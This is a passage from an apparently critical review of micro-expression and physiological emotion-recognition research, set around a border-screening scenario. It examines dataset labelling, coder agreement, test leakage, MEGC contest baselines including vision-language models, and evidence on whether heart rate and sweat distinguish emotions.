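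CASME II also has a category called "repression", for lowered lip corners or a raised chin. The label means that someone is trying to hold something back, but it doesn't identify what. A program that recognised repression would therefore have found what Ekman and Friesen call a deception clue, rather than leakage.

### What coder agreement measures

Dataset makers usually report a reliability score to show that their labels are sound. For two coders, the formula is:

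R = 2 × (action units that both coders recorded) ÷ (all action units recorded by the first coder + all recorded by the second)

Suppose the first coder records action units 4 (lowered brow) and 7 (tightened eyelids), and the second records those two and action unit 10 (raised upper lip). They agree on two units, and their lists have five entries in total, so R = 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the second coder had recorded only units 4 and 7, R would be 1.

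If the coders agree perfectly on the movements but one calls the expression anger and the other calls it disgust, R is still 1, because the formula doesn't include emotion labels. Published datasets contain very similar cases. *Objective Class-based Micro-Expression Recognition through Simultaneous Action Unit Detection and Feature Aggregation* (2020) shows three clips from SAMM and CASME II in which the coders recorded only units 4 and 7, but the clips are labelled "anger", "disgust" and "others".

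The agreement scores are respectable: 0.82 for SAMM, which had three coders and adapted the formula, 0.83 for DFME, 0.84 for MMME and 0.85 for CASME II. They are slightly inflated, however, because the formula doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two coders who both expect a lowered brow in most clips will often agree about it, even when the movement is hard to see.

DFME's seven annotators did compare emotions. Each chose an emotion separately, and a label needed at least four votes. If a second round of voting after discussion also failed, the clip went into "others". Zhao and colleagues measured the agreement between the annotators with Fleiss's kappa:

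κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

The reported kappa for DFME, which measures how much annotators agreed beyond chance, is 0.72. Given the dataset's mix of emotions, two annotators would choose the same emotion by chance about 19% of the time, so this kappa means they actually did so about 77% of the time.

That is good agreement, but all seven annotators judged the face knowing which film the participant had been watching and what she had reported. If she misremembered, they could easily all agree on the wrong answer.

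### Labels that restate the movement

If coders derive an emotion label from action units, the label adds no information beyond which muscles moved. In *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis*, Varanka, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how well a program could predict the emotion label from the list of action units in each clip, without the video. Their score counts every emotion equally, and 100 is perfect. The table includes results for 4DME, a dataset of three-dimensional face recordings that has several kinds of label for the same clips.

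| Dataset | Main basis of the emotion label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAMM | Experts' judgement after the recordings | 96.1 |
| MMEW | Action units | 95.8 |
| CASME II | Action units, film and self-report | 87.2 |
| 4DME | Emotion the film was meant to produce | 49.8 |
| 4DME | Participants' own reports | 34.9 |

The action units predict the label almost perfectly where coders worked mainly from the face, but badly where participants said what they felt. Varanka and colleagues tested the program on the same clips it had learned from, which usually inflates scores, so even 34.9 may be too high.

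These movements may still be related to feelings despite the low score, because people misreport their emotions, rare emotions pull this kind of score down, and a list of action units leaves out details such as speed and strength. But the two rows for 4DME describe the same faces, so differences between participants or cameras can't explain why neither the films nor the reports match the movements well. A program could therefore score highly on SAMM by detecting which muscles moved and reproducing the experts' labelling habits, without any information about what the participants felt.

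The same facial movement can receive different emotion labels. CASME II has 20 clips in which the only action unit is 14, the dimple. Coders labelled three of them happiness, two repression and 15 "others". In CAS(ME)3, clips with a lowered brow are spread across seven labels, including happiness and anger.

Papers also give conflicting accounts of where labels came from. Davison and colleagues say that for SAMM they chose films in advance instead of collecting self-reports after the experiment, but Ben and colleagues say in their survey that SAMM's labels drew on self-reports. Varanka and colleagues say in one place that the labels in CAS(ME)3 come only from action units, and in another that they are self-reported.

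One response is to give up emotion labels. Davison, Merghani and Yap (2017), in *Objective Classes for Micro-Facial Expression Recognition*, proposed grouping clips by action units alone, which they said would remove "the potential bias of human reporting". Varanka and colleagues also prefer action units. These labels are consistent and describe only what a camera can record. But self-reports, though flawed, are the only evidence in most of these datasets of what a particular person felt. Without them, a program can show the border officer that the traveller's inner brows rose, but someone still has to decide what that means.

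Datasets made from public video can't be labelled by self-report, because nobody asked the people in the video how they felt. Wang and colleagues took TriCoME's categories from 4DME's coding scheme, which converts action units into emotions. They dropped the scheme's "repression" category because players kept opening their mouths to speak, which made the timing rules hard to apply. Under this scheme, 98 of the 191 clips are labelled surprise, 56 positive and 37 negative.

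The 98 are hard to interpret. Schemes of this kind usually count raised brows as surprise, and people also raise their brows to stress a word, which Werewolf players have good reason to do. The players had roles to hide, but it is unknown whether they were hiding a feeling when their faces moved. TriCoME's coders still agreed with each other more closely than the coders of any of the film datasets, with a score of 0.89.

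### Missing faces and missing feelings

Some emotions are much easier to produce in a laboratory than others. A film of someone eating worms disgusts most people, while few films reliably produce contempt. DFME's 7,526 clips include 2,528 of disgust and 401 of contempt. The smaller datasets have very few clips of some emotions, or none. SAMM has seven clips of fear and three of sadness, and more than half of its clips are labelled "others". CASME II has no category for fear, so a program trained only on it could not label an expression as fear.

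The number of clips labelled "others" depends partly on the labelling rules. In CASME II, 102 of the 247 clips have this label. MMME had no such category, so its coders assigned each of the 634 micro-expressions to one of seven emotions. Nothing suggests that MMME's participants had clearer feelings than those in other datasets. A program trained on MMME would never learn that some brief movements fit none of the seven emotions.

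The participants are also unrepresentative. All of DFME's participants were from China, most were students or university staff, and none was over 40. CASME II's participants were Chinese too, with an average age of 22. SMIC's were ten Asian people, nine white people and one African. SAMM is the most varied, with ages from 19 to 57, but 17 of its 32 participants were White British, and eight other ethnic groups had one person each.

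A border camera would see people of every age from most countries. These datasets can't be used to predict how well software would work on those people, or whether it would repeat the bias against Black faces that Rhue found in commercial emotion recognition. SAMM has too few Black participants for a meaningful test, and the Chinese datasets have none.

### Who agreed to be recorded

The laboratory participants gave consent. Those in CASME II signed a form and could leave at any time. Davison and colleagues warned participants that the films might upset them, and asked after each one whether they were happy to continue. DFME's participants could also choose whether their faces appeared in publications. However, recordings can be shared widely, and volunteers can't easily foresee who will use them. The CAS(ME)3 team asks applicants to sign a licence agreement and reviews each request, which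 gives the team some control over who uses the recordings.

Wang and colleagues didn't recruit the Werewolf players. They justify using the matches by saying that the videos were already public and that they made no new recordings. To protect the players' privacy and the uploaders' rights, they don't distribute any footage. Researchers who sign an agreement instead receive a file with the address of each video, the times of the micro-expressions, the action units, the emotion labels and a transcript of the players' speech.

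This helps a player who gets a video taken down, because the file then no longer leads to her face. But while the video is online, anyone with the file can find the exact moment at which an identifiable person supposedly leaked a negative emotion. The players chose to play a game of deception in public, but that isn't the same as agreeing to have strangers label their hidden feelings, and Wang and colleagues don't report asking them. The labelling is therefore a covert inference, although a mild one, since nobody is using it to make decisions about the players.

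TriCoME has only 16 players, and the researchers might have been able to reach some of them through the accounts that posted the matches, to ask for permission and to ask what they remembered feeling. Memories of an old game would be weak evidence, but they would be the only evidence in TriCoME that did not come from the coding scheme or the conversation.

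## How software finds and classifies micro-expressions, and how well

Wang and colleagues trained a program on TriCoME, and it gives 86% of the clips the same label as the coders did. In a 2025 contest, a different program had to find the micro-expressions itself in uncut videos, and it found 9 of 245. The programs worked on different videos, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But much of the gap exists because people had already found the micro-expressions for the first program.

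### From a video to a label

At the border desk, software would have to find an expression in a continuous video of the traveller and label it "fear". It starts by locating her face and aligning it, shifting and rotating each image until the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. Li, Wei and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning for Micro-expression Recognition* (2021) that micro-expressions are so faint that even slight head movements can spoil the result.

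*MMME* used a simpler method. It found the face in the first frame of each clip and cropped every other frame to the same rectangle, because detecting the face separately in each frame can make the picture jitter. This is reasonable when someone sits still for half a second, but footage of a traveller who nods or glances at her passport would need proper alignment.

Software can also magnify small movements, though Li and colleagues warn that this adds distortions. Some programs ignore the area around the eyes to avoid mistaking blinks for expressions, but they then miss tightened eyelids, which can accompany negative emotions.

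The next step is spotting, in which a typical program scores every frame by how likely it is to belong to a micro-expression and joins neighbouring high-scoring frames into an interval. It then looks for the onset and the apex within that interval. Many classifiers use only these two frames, because comparing them shows the movement at its largest. In the usual tests of recognition, human coders have already marked both. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Region-Aware Instance Consistency Learning for Micro-Expression Recognition*, report a method that beat earlier ones on four datasets without any marked apex frames, so programs may come to depend less on coders to mark the apex.

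Many programs compare the two frames by calculating optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved. Each pixel gets two numbers, u for sideways movement and v for movement up or down. If the traveller's inner brow rises by two pixels, v is 2 for the pixels there and close to 0 for her cheeks. If she lifts her whole head by two pixels, v is 2 across her whole face.

Optical strain helps to separate these two cases. It measures how differently neighbouring pixels move, as they do when skin stretches or bunches up:

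strain = √[(∂u/∂x)² + (∂v/∂y)² + ½(∂u/∂y + ∂v/∂x)²]

Here ∂v/∂y is the rate at which vertical movement changes moving up the image, and the other terms work the same way. If the brow rises two pixels and the skin ten pixels higher stays still, v changes by about 0.2 per pixel, so the strain there is about 0.2. If the whole head rises, v is the same everywhere and the strain is zero. A head turn is harder to cancel out because the nose and ears move by different amounts in the image.

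In the last step, a neural network turns these measurements into a score for each emotion category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label. The network is trained on coders' labels, so at best it reproduces them.

### Measuring recognition

Most researchers use leave-one-subject-out testing. They train the program on everyone in a dataset except one person, test it on that person's clips, and repeat this for each person. TriCoME has 16 people, so Wang and colleagues trained their program 16 times. Testing this way prevents a program from scoring well just because it has learned a particular person's face. In a laboratory dataset, though, the test person still sat in the same room as the others, faced the same camera and usually watched the same films.

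Accuracy is the share of all clips that the program labels correctly. It can mislead when one category is much larger than the rest, so researchers also report two measures that count every category equally. The first, unweighted average recall (UAR), is the average of the recalls for all the categories. A category's recall is the share of its clips that the program labels correctly.

The second, unweighted F1 (UF1), also penalises a program for overusing a label. It is the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, where each F1 is:

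F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of clips in the category that the program labels correctly. FP is the number of other clips that it wrongly puts in the category, and FN is the number of clips in the category that it misses.

Suppose a program labels 20 clips, of which 12 are negative, five are surprise and three are positive:

| True category | Clips | Correct (TP) | Missed (FN) | Wrongly given this label (FP) | Recall | F1 |
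|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 12 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Surprise | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Positive | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The program labels 15 of the 20 clips correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Its UAR is 0.62 and its UF1 is 0.66, because it does badly on the two smaller categories. A program that labeled every clip "negative" would be 60% accurate, but its UAR would be 0.33 and its UF1 0.25.

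### Scores on ready-cut clips

HTNet, the most accurate program in *MMME*, labelled 75% of the clips correctly with three categories and 48% with seven. Five of MMME's seven emotions are negative, and they account for 437 of its 634 clips. If the three-category test groups them together, as is usual, always answering "negative" would be 69% accurate. HTNet's 75% is not much better, but its UF1 of 0.71 is far above the 0.27 for always answering "negative", so it distinguishes the categories to some extent.

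With seven categories, always answering "disgust" would be right for 26% of the clips. HTNet did best on fear and disgust, correctly classifying 58% and 57% of those clips, but only 40% of the surprise clips. It would therefore mislabel about two in five brief displays of fear, even if each had already been cut out of the video.

HTNet's score also depends heavily on the dataset. The table gives its UF1 with three categories. The TriCoME score comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others come from *MMME*.

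| Dataset | Frames per second | HTNet's UF1 |
|---|---|---|
| CASME II | 200 | 0.91 |
| SAMM | 200 | 0.81 |
| SMIC | 100 | 0.80 |
| MMME | 150 | 0.71 |
| TriCoME | About 30 | 0.64 |
| CAS(ME)3 | 30 | 0.58 |

The two lowest scores were on the datasets filmed with the two slowest cameras, perhaps because a slow camera can miss the moment when a movement is strongest. But the datasets also differ in their participants, situations and labels, so these scores can't show how much the camera matters. Other programs' scores also vary between datasets. RCN-A, for example, scored 0.85 on CASME II but 0.39 on CAS(ME)3. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a score of 0.91 for software that would score 0.58 on a different set of clips.

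Wang and colleagues' own program does better than HTNet on TriCoME. It can use the player's voice, a transcript and the previous turn. The table compares several versions of the program with always giving the same answer.

| Version | Accuracy | UF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "surprise" | 51% | 0.23 |
| Voice and words only | 70% | 0.59 |
| Voice, words and preceding turn | 80% | 0.71 |
| Face only | 83% | 0.78 |
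| Face and speech simply joined together | 74% | 0.71 |
| Full program | 86% | 0.83 |

The full program uses the face alone when its confidence in the face-based answer is at least 80%, and otherwise adds the speech and dialogue. It scored three percentage points higher than the face-only version, a difference of about six clips out of 191. Simply combining the face and speech did worse than using the face alone.

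The labels in TriCoME come from facial movements, yet a program given no facial data got 80% of the labels right. What the players were saying must therefore predict a good deal about how their faces moved. This could be because speech and facial movements both reflect feelings, but it could also be because people raise their brows to stress a word.

The 86% is probably somewhat optimistic. Wang and colleagues chose the face model by comparing four candidates on these same clips. A version that learned its own confidence threshold had a UF1 of 0.79, so if they chose the 80% threshold because it scored best, that inflated the result further. The players also came from only seven matches. When the model was tested on one player's clips, its training data could include opponents from the same conversation. Excluding a whole match from training and testing on that match would be stricter.

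### When test answers leak into training

Choosing part of a program by its test results is a form of data leakage, because it lets information from the test into the training. Varanka and colleagues found a serious form of this in micro-expression research. A neural network learns by going through the training clips many times, and its score on new clips rises and falls from one pass to the next. Some researchers checked the test score after every pass and kept the highest score.

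In leave-one-subject-out testing, picking the training pass with the best test score means choosing a different stopping point for each person. One widely used collection combines 442 clips of 68 people from CASME II, SAMM and SMIC, an average of six or seven clips per person. That is so few that a training pass can get most of a person's clips right by chance. Nobody could pick the best pass this way at a border, where there are no correct answers to check against.

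Varanka and colleagues found this error in the public code of NMER, an entry in a 2019 contest. They then ran NMER and two other entries with and without the error. The scores are UF1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Program | Stopping point chosen on test clips | Stopping point fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| NMER | 77.2 | 49.6 |
| STSTNet | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Off-ApexNet | 83.8 | 70.3 |

NMER also scored 49.6 with the proper method, which is to set aside some of the training clips to choose the stopping point. Varanka and colleagues list eight articles whose public code probably contains the error and 22 that compare their results with NMER's inflated score. Many other researchers publish no code, which makes their results hard to check.

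On CASME II alone, the error raised Off-ApexNet's score from 77 to 93. The scores for older datasets in *MMME* seem to come from the programs' developers, since its table is blank where a developer's paper gave no figure. HTNet's 0.91 on CASME II may be sound, but this error could also produce a score that high.

Test data can also leak into training when researchers enlarge a small dataset with artificial clips, if the generator that made them learned from the test clips. Papers also calculate F1 differently. Giving more weight to larger categories raises the score, and averaging separate scores for each person lowers it.

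A better test uses a dataset the program wasn't trained on. Varanka and colleagues trained programs on five datasets, tested them on a sixth, and repeated this until each of the six had been the test set. The programs had to detect action units rather than emotions, because the datasets label emotions differently. One program, Off-ApexNet, averaged an F1 of 39.5 out of 100 across 12 action units, compared with 17.8 for a program that always marked the action unit as present.

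Off-ApexNet detected brow movements well, scoring 75 for raised inner brows and 86 for lowered brows. It scored 32 for raised lip corners and only 3 for raised cheeks, which is worse than always answering "present". Software can therefore detect the traveller's brow movement fairly well in unfamiliar footage. The cheek movement that helps distinguish a felt smile from a masking one is much harder to detect.

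More training data may improve these scores. When Varanka and colleagues tested a large general-purpose network on CASME II, it scored 0.6 after training on one dataset and 29.4 after training on five. DFME, which they did not use, has more than three times as many clips as their six datasets combined.

### Finding micro-expressions in uncut video

All these recognition scores come from tests in which somebody had already found the micro-expression. *Advances in Facial Micro-Expression Detection and Recognition* (2025) calls this arrangement "idealized". The website of the Micro-Expression Grand Challenge, a contest that began in 2018, also calls recognition alone "ill-posed" for continuous video (MEGC, 2025).

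In spotting tests, a detection usually counts as correct if the time it shares with the interval that coders marked is at least half of the total time the two intervals cover together. For example, if a micro-expression lasts 400 milliseconds and a program marks an interval of the same length that starts 100 milliseconds late, the two share 300 of 500 milliseconds, or 60%, so the detection counts as correct. If the program's interval starts 200 milliseconds late, they share only 200 of 600, so the detection counts as a false alarm and the micro-expression as a miss.

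*MMME* compares five spotting programs. MSOF, from 2025, did best on every dataset. In the table, precision is the share of MSOF's detections that were correct, and recall is the share of micro-expressions it found.

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMM | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| CASME II | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| CAS(ME)3 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| MMME | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

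The last F1 doesn't match its precision and recall, which would give 0.42, but the difference doesn't change the overall result. On every dataset, at least half of MSOF's detections were false alarms, and it missed more than half of the micro-expressions.

The MMME figures allow a rough estimate of how well the two steps would work together. MSOF's detections were correct 44% of the time, and HTNet chose the right label out of seven for 48% of the ready-cut clips. If HTNet did equally well on the clips that MSOF found, only about one in five of the labels the officer saw would belong to a real micro-expression and match the coders' choice. About four in five micro-expressions would be missed or mislabeled. These estimates are for people who were trying to keep still in front of a high-speed camera.

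The 2025 Grand Challenge tested both steps in sequence on 30 long videos. *MEGC2025* (Fan, Yap and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a baseline, a program the organisers run for entrants to compare against. It found 9 of 245 micro-expressions and raised 332 false alarms. It had trained on a dataset with only 57 micro-expressions, so the result is not the best that software could do. The winning teams presumably did better, but MEGC ranks them without giving their scores.

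Even this contest was easier than real use in one respect, because its rules leave micro-expressions labelled "others" out of the classification score. Wang and colleagues also left eight such clips out of their recognition test. Software at a border could not skip the movements that fit no category, because it would have no way to identify them.

### Vision-language models and the 2026 challenge

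Vision-language models answer written questions about images or video. They learn from far more material than any micro-expression dataset contains, so they might overcome the shortage of micro-expression clips. The organisers built the 2026 Grand Challenge around these models. Entrants' models had to answer questions about 24 short clips, such as which emotion a face showed, and about 30 long videos, such as how many micro-expressions occurred.

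*MEGC2026* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports baselines for two Qwen models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns). Without training on micro-expressions, each had a UAR of 0.333 and a UF1 of 0.256 when classifying expressions as positive, negative or surprise. Fan and colleagues take these scores as a sign of "some basic capability for coarse emotional discrimination".

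A model that ignored the video could have got the same scores. Suppose 15 of the 24 clips belong to one category and the model always picks that category. Its recall is 1 for that category and 0 for the other two, so its UAR is 0.333. Its F1 is 2 × 15 ÷ (2 × 15 + 9 + 0) = 0.769 for that category and 0 for the other two, so its UF1 is 0.769 ÷ 3 = 0.256.

The separate scores for the two clip sources also fit this explanation. Giving the same answer for every clip produces a UF1 of 0.242 if that answer is right for 4 of the 7 SAMM clips, and 0.262 if it is right for 11 of the 17 CAS(ME)3 clips. Both match the reported scores, and 4 and 11 add up to 15. The larger model's UAR of 0.382 on the CAS(ME)3 clips doesn't fit. It is also hard to reconcile with that model's overall score, so it may be a misprint.

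Training on micro-expression clips left the larger model's two overall scores unchanged and raised the smaller model's UF1 to 0.33. With six emotions to choose from, neither model scored above 0.08. In the 2025 tests, Fan and colleagues also gave the smaller model only the onset, apex and offset frames instead of the whole clip, and its UF1 rose from 0.26 to 0.37 without any training. But people had to mark those frames first, and with only 24 clips, a few lucky answers could account for the gain.

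On the long videos, the models' counts of micro-expressions were off by 6.6 to 8.0 on average. These appear to be the same 30 videos used in 2025, which contain about eight micro-expressions each, so a model that always answered "none" would be off by about eight. When asked whether a particular expression was a micro-expression or an ordinary one, the models had an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 0.50 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

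According to MEGC, the contest's final ranking averages the emotion scores with measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Training raised the larger model's score on one of these wording measures from 0.07 to 0.20, while its UF1 for six emotions fell from 0.08 to 0.05. An entrant could therefore rise in the ranking with a model that matches the reference wording more closely, even if it recognises emotions no better.

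These baselines are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. Both models are small, and for the long videos the organisers trained them on only ten people because computing resources were limited. Fan and colleagues (2026) give no scores for the teams that entered. A vision-language model with more thorough training had won the question-answering task in 2025. In *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that such general models now compete with specialised ones at recognising emotions in general, though not micro-expressions specifically, when suitably prompted or adapted. Much larger models may do far better on the challenge, but a high score would still measure only agreement with coders on 24 clips.

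### What would show real-world accuracy

A convincing test would use uncut video of people talking to an officer in the kind of place where the software would be used. Most of these people would have nothing to hide, and none would appear in the footage used to develop the software. The developers would hand over the finished program before filming began, so that they couldn't adjust it to the results.

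The testers would have to know, as well as anyone can, what each person felt and whether that person was hiding it. The testers could use random assignment and private reports, as a good experiment on leakage would. If the correct answers came from coders looking at the same faces, the test would again measure only agreement with coders.

The most useful result would be a count of how many flagged people were hiding the feeling the software named and how many weren't. UF1 doesn't give these counts because its value depends on the mix of clips in the test. The trial would also have to be large, because even if the software raised no false alarms among 300 people with nothing to hide, its actual false-alarm rate could still be about one in a hundred. At that rate, officers at an airport with 50,000 such passengers a day would wrongly stop about 500 of them.

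The testers should also run a program that uses only speech, head movements and ordinary expressions. If it did just as well, there would be no reason to look for micro-expressions. In TriCoME, a program got 80% of the labels right without using facial data, which suggests that such a program could do well.

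## What heart rate, sweat and other body signals add

The traveller at the border can try to keep her face still, but she can't order her heart to slow down or her palms to stop sweating. This is the main reason systems that look for hidden feelings also measure body signals. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of emotion-recognition programs on 19 datasets, describes sweating and pulse as "a direct, involuntary window into emotional states". The signals are largely involuntary, but psychologists disagree about whether they show which emotion a person feels or only how aroused the person is.

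### What the sensors pick up

Most of these signals come from the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch becomes more active when a person is aroused, and its parasympathetic branch dominates at rest. According to *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, skin conductance mainly reflects sympathetic activity, while several measures of heart rate variability reflect parasympathetic activity.

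A device measures electrodermal activity by passing a tiny current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers. Researchers separate the slowly changing level of conductance from brief peaks, which they call skin conductance responses.

Heart rate variability requires the exact time of each beat, which chest electrodes provide. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences:

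RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between neighbouring intervals)

Suppose four intervals between heartbeats last 800, 850, 810 and 830 milliseconds. They average 822.5 milliseconds, or about 73 beats a minute. The differences between successive intervals are 50, −40 and 20 milliseconds. The squares of these differences average 1,500, and RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 39 milliseconds. Another person could have the same heart rate but a much lower RMSSD if her heartbeats were more evenly spaced.

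A belt around the chest records breathing. Skin temperature falls when blood vessels near the surface narrow, which may happen in fear. *MMME* recorded electroencephalograms using 64 electrodes on each participant's scalp.

People have some control over these signals, though hiding a racing pulse is much harder than holding back a frown. The traveller can deliberately breathe slowly, which also changes her heart rate variability because the heart speeds up slightly with each in-breath. She could also raise her arousal by silently doing sums at the desk, as several of the experiments that Singh and colleagues compare did with mental arithmetic.

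### Whether the body distinguishes emotions

On one view, each emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint", a pattern of changes that is similar whenever the emotion occurs. On the opposing view, the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do. An angry person may shout, cry or freeze, which make different demands on the heart and lungs.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) tested the two views by combining 202 laboratory studies covering more than 8,000 participants. It compared each bodily measure during an emotion with the participants' resting level. The table gives some of the average changes, measured in standard deviations. A change of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

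| Condition | Skin conductance responses | Heart rate | Breathing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| Disgust | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fear | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Sadness | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.21 | About 0 |

Skin conductance responses increased by a similar amount in all five emotions and much less in the neutral condition. They can therefore help show that someone is emotional, but they are nearly useless for telling fear from happiness.

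Heart rate looks a little more informative, since it rose in anger and fear and hardly changed in disgust. But results for the same emotion varied widely between studies. The heart rate figure for sadness may also be a copying error, because the paper prints the same average and margin of error for blood pressure. Breathing sped up most in anger, but that average comes from only 109 people, and results differed greatly between studies.

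An emotion might still have a recognisable combination of changes even if no single measure identifies it. Siegel and colleagues trained a program to sort the results into the six conditions using all the measures together. It was right 31.5% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing evenly among the conditions. But anger was so common in the collection that always answering "anger" would have been right about 31% of the time, assuming the test had the same mix of conditions.

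This result doesn't support fingerprints, but it is weak evidence against them. Each case was the average of a group of participants, and more than half of the measurements were missing, so an algorithm estimated them. Barrett, whose theory predicts that bodily responses will vary, was also one of the two senior authors.

An earlier review, Kreibig's *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010), was more favourable. Kreibig covered 134 publications and found considerable differences between emotions after dividing them into subtypes, such as disgust at contamination and disgust at injuries. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig reported the most typical response for each emotion without giving larger studies more weight. Subtypes would also make detection harder, because a detector would have to recognise several patterns for each emotion.

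Positive emotions seem especially hard to identify from body signals. In a meta-analysis of 120 articles and 6,546 people, Behnke (2022) found that 11 positive emotions, including amusement, pride and gratitude, produced either no increase in bodily activity or weak and highly variable increases.

Body signals may still carry some information about valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* summarises research linking skin conductance to arousal and heart rate to valence. But the link between heart rate and valence can't be simple, because Siegel and colleagues found that heart rate rose on average in both happiness and fear.

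None of these averages comes from people hiding their feelings, because Siegel and colleagues left out 43 studies in which participants had to regulate their emotions. Suppressing an emotion takes effort, and effort can raise arousal, so a fast pulse in someone keeping a straight face could come from the feeling, the effort of hiding it, or both.

### What programs can do with many signals

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from machine learning. *Emotion recognition based on the temporal patterns of electroencephalogram signals* (Ma, 2026) combined brain recordings with skin conductance from 42 adults. The program distinguished between neutral, happiness, sadness and fear with 87% accuracy in people whose data had not been used to train it. This is far above the 25% expected from guessing, and hard to explain if the signals reflected only arousal.

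A viewer's brain responds to the sights and sounds of a film as well as to the feelings it produces. If the same clips appear in training and testing, a program can learn to recognise the clip rather than the feeling from the viewer's brain activity. A stricter test would use new people and new clips.

The choice of clips can also make emotions look more distinct than they are. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers usually pick material that separates the categories as clearly as possible. A traveller who is both nervous about her visa and annoyed by the queue is harder to categorize.

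Other results are lower. *LLaMAC* used brain activity, sweat, pulse, skin temperature and breathing to distinguish five states, and was right 68% of the time. It was better at identifying fun, anger and fear than sadness and neutral states. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) used only heart and sweat signals and reached 53% with four classes. The studies had different participants and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but both of the better results used scalp electrodes.

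Programs that use heart and sweat signals do better when they only have to choose between two categories, such as high and low arousal. Singh and colleagues converted the labels in their 19 datasets to high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. Programs trained on one kind of dataset often worked on another. For example, programs trained on recordings from daily life had an F1 score of 0.79 on laboratory recordings.

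This is good evidence that the signals carry over between settings, but "high arousal" is a broad label. Some datasets include running, jumping and aerobic exercise. Where participants had not rated their own arousal, Singh and colleagues inferred it from the task or other information. A program can therefore get the label right by detecting physical effort, even when no emotion is involved.

In *egoEMOTION*, Jammot, Braun and colleagues (2025) asked the same 43 people about both their arousal and their specific emotions. Participants watched film clips and then did activities such as eating unpleasant jelly beans, playing a horror game and writing a letter to someone they had lost. Afterwards they rated their arousal on a seven-point scale and divided 100 points between eight emotions and neutral, so they could report mixed feelings.

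Jammot and colleagues wanted these more detailed reports because fear, sadness, disgust and anger are all unpleasant and high in arousal, so "high" and "low" labels can't separate them. Eye-tracking gave better estimates than the body signals, which is some evidence against the idea that the body reveals more than behaviour.

Some evidence supports a middle position. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain combinations of bodily changes occurred more often during some emotional films than others. But the films always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the differences, and the participants were all healthy older adults.

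Body signals can improve a guess about someone's emotion, particularly when they include brain activity. Heart rate and sweat alone are better supported as signs of arousal than as signs of a specific emotion such as fear.

### Before and after a micro-expression

A narrower claim is that the body reacts at the moment a micro-expression appears. If it does, software could use a change in pulse to confirm that a brief movement of the brow came from an emotion. *MMME* provides the most detailed test of this claim. It recorded faces and bodies together while people watched films and tried to keep still.

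The researchers compared signals just before and just after the apex of each micro-expression, using windows of 3, 5, 10 and 15 seconds. In the 5-second windows, average heart rate rose from 72.5 to 73.2 beats a minute (p = 0.021). The standard deviation between recordings was about 7 beats a minute, ten times the size of the change. In the 10- and 15-second windows, average heart rate changed by less than 0.1 beats a minute.

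A short rise would look smaller in a longer window, so its disappearance doesn't prove it was a fluke. But the researchers tested 48 features, most in all four windows, and report no correction for the number of tests. Correcting just for the three windows in which they tested average heart rate would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.017, and the result would no longer be significant.

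For the three shorter windows, the paper lists 37 significant differences out of about 140 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven, so it is unlikely to explain them all. Many of the 37 are near-duplicates, such as the mean and the median interval between heartbeats, so they aren't 37 separate findings. Still, some body signals often differed before and after the apex.

It is unclear whether these changes were related to the micro-expressions, because the paper reports no comparison with moments when the same people were watching the same films and no micro-expression occurred. The film itself could have caused the changes. A sudden scream in a horror scene might make everyone's heart beat faster, whether or not their face moved. A reminder from the experimenter to keep still might do the same.

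Average skin conductance fell after the apex, from 6.72 to 6.43 in the 10-second windows and by more in the 15-second windows. These differences were much more statistically significant than the change in heart rate, but a burst of arousal would raise conductance. Conductance may have been drifting down as people sat quietly, in which case it would also have fallen around moments chosen at random.

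A second analysis is more suggestive. Heart rate was rising faster than its average for that viewing at the apex of 464 of the 634 micro-expressions, or 73%. One would expect roughly half at random moments, but the researchers again did not measure this, so the true figure might be higher or lower.

The researchers used this finding to filter the output of software that spots micro-expressions, discarding any detection where heart rate was not rising faster than average. With the filter, the share of detections that were correct rose from 44% to 48% for MSOF, the best of the five programs tested. According to the paper, the filter did not reduce the number of real micro-expressions that any of the programs found.

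That is hard to believe, because 27% of the real micro-expressions fail the filter's test. If the filter had removed 27% of MSOF's correct detections, the program would have found about 30% of all micro-expressions instead of 41%, and its F1 score would have been about 0.37, the same as without the filter.

### Adding body signals to video

*MMME* also tested whether body signals help identify the emotion in a micro-expression that coders have already isolated. One program classified the face, another the brain recording, and five more the other signals. A weighted vote then decided the emotion, with a program's vote for an emotion counting more if the program had been more accurate for that emotion.

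| Signals used | Accuracy, three categories | Accuracy, seven categories |
|---|---|---|
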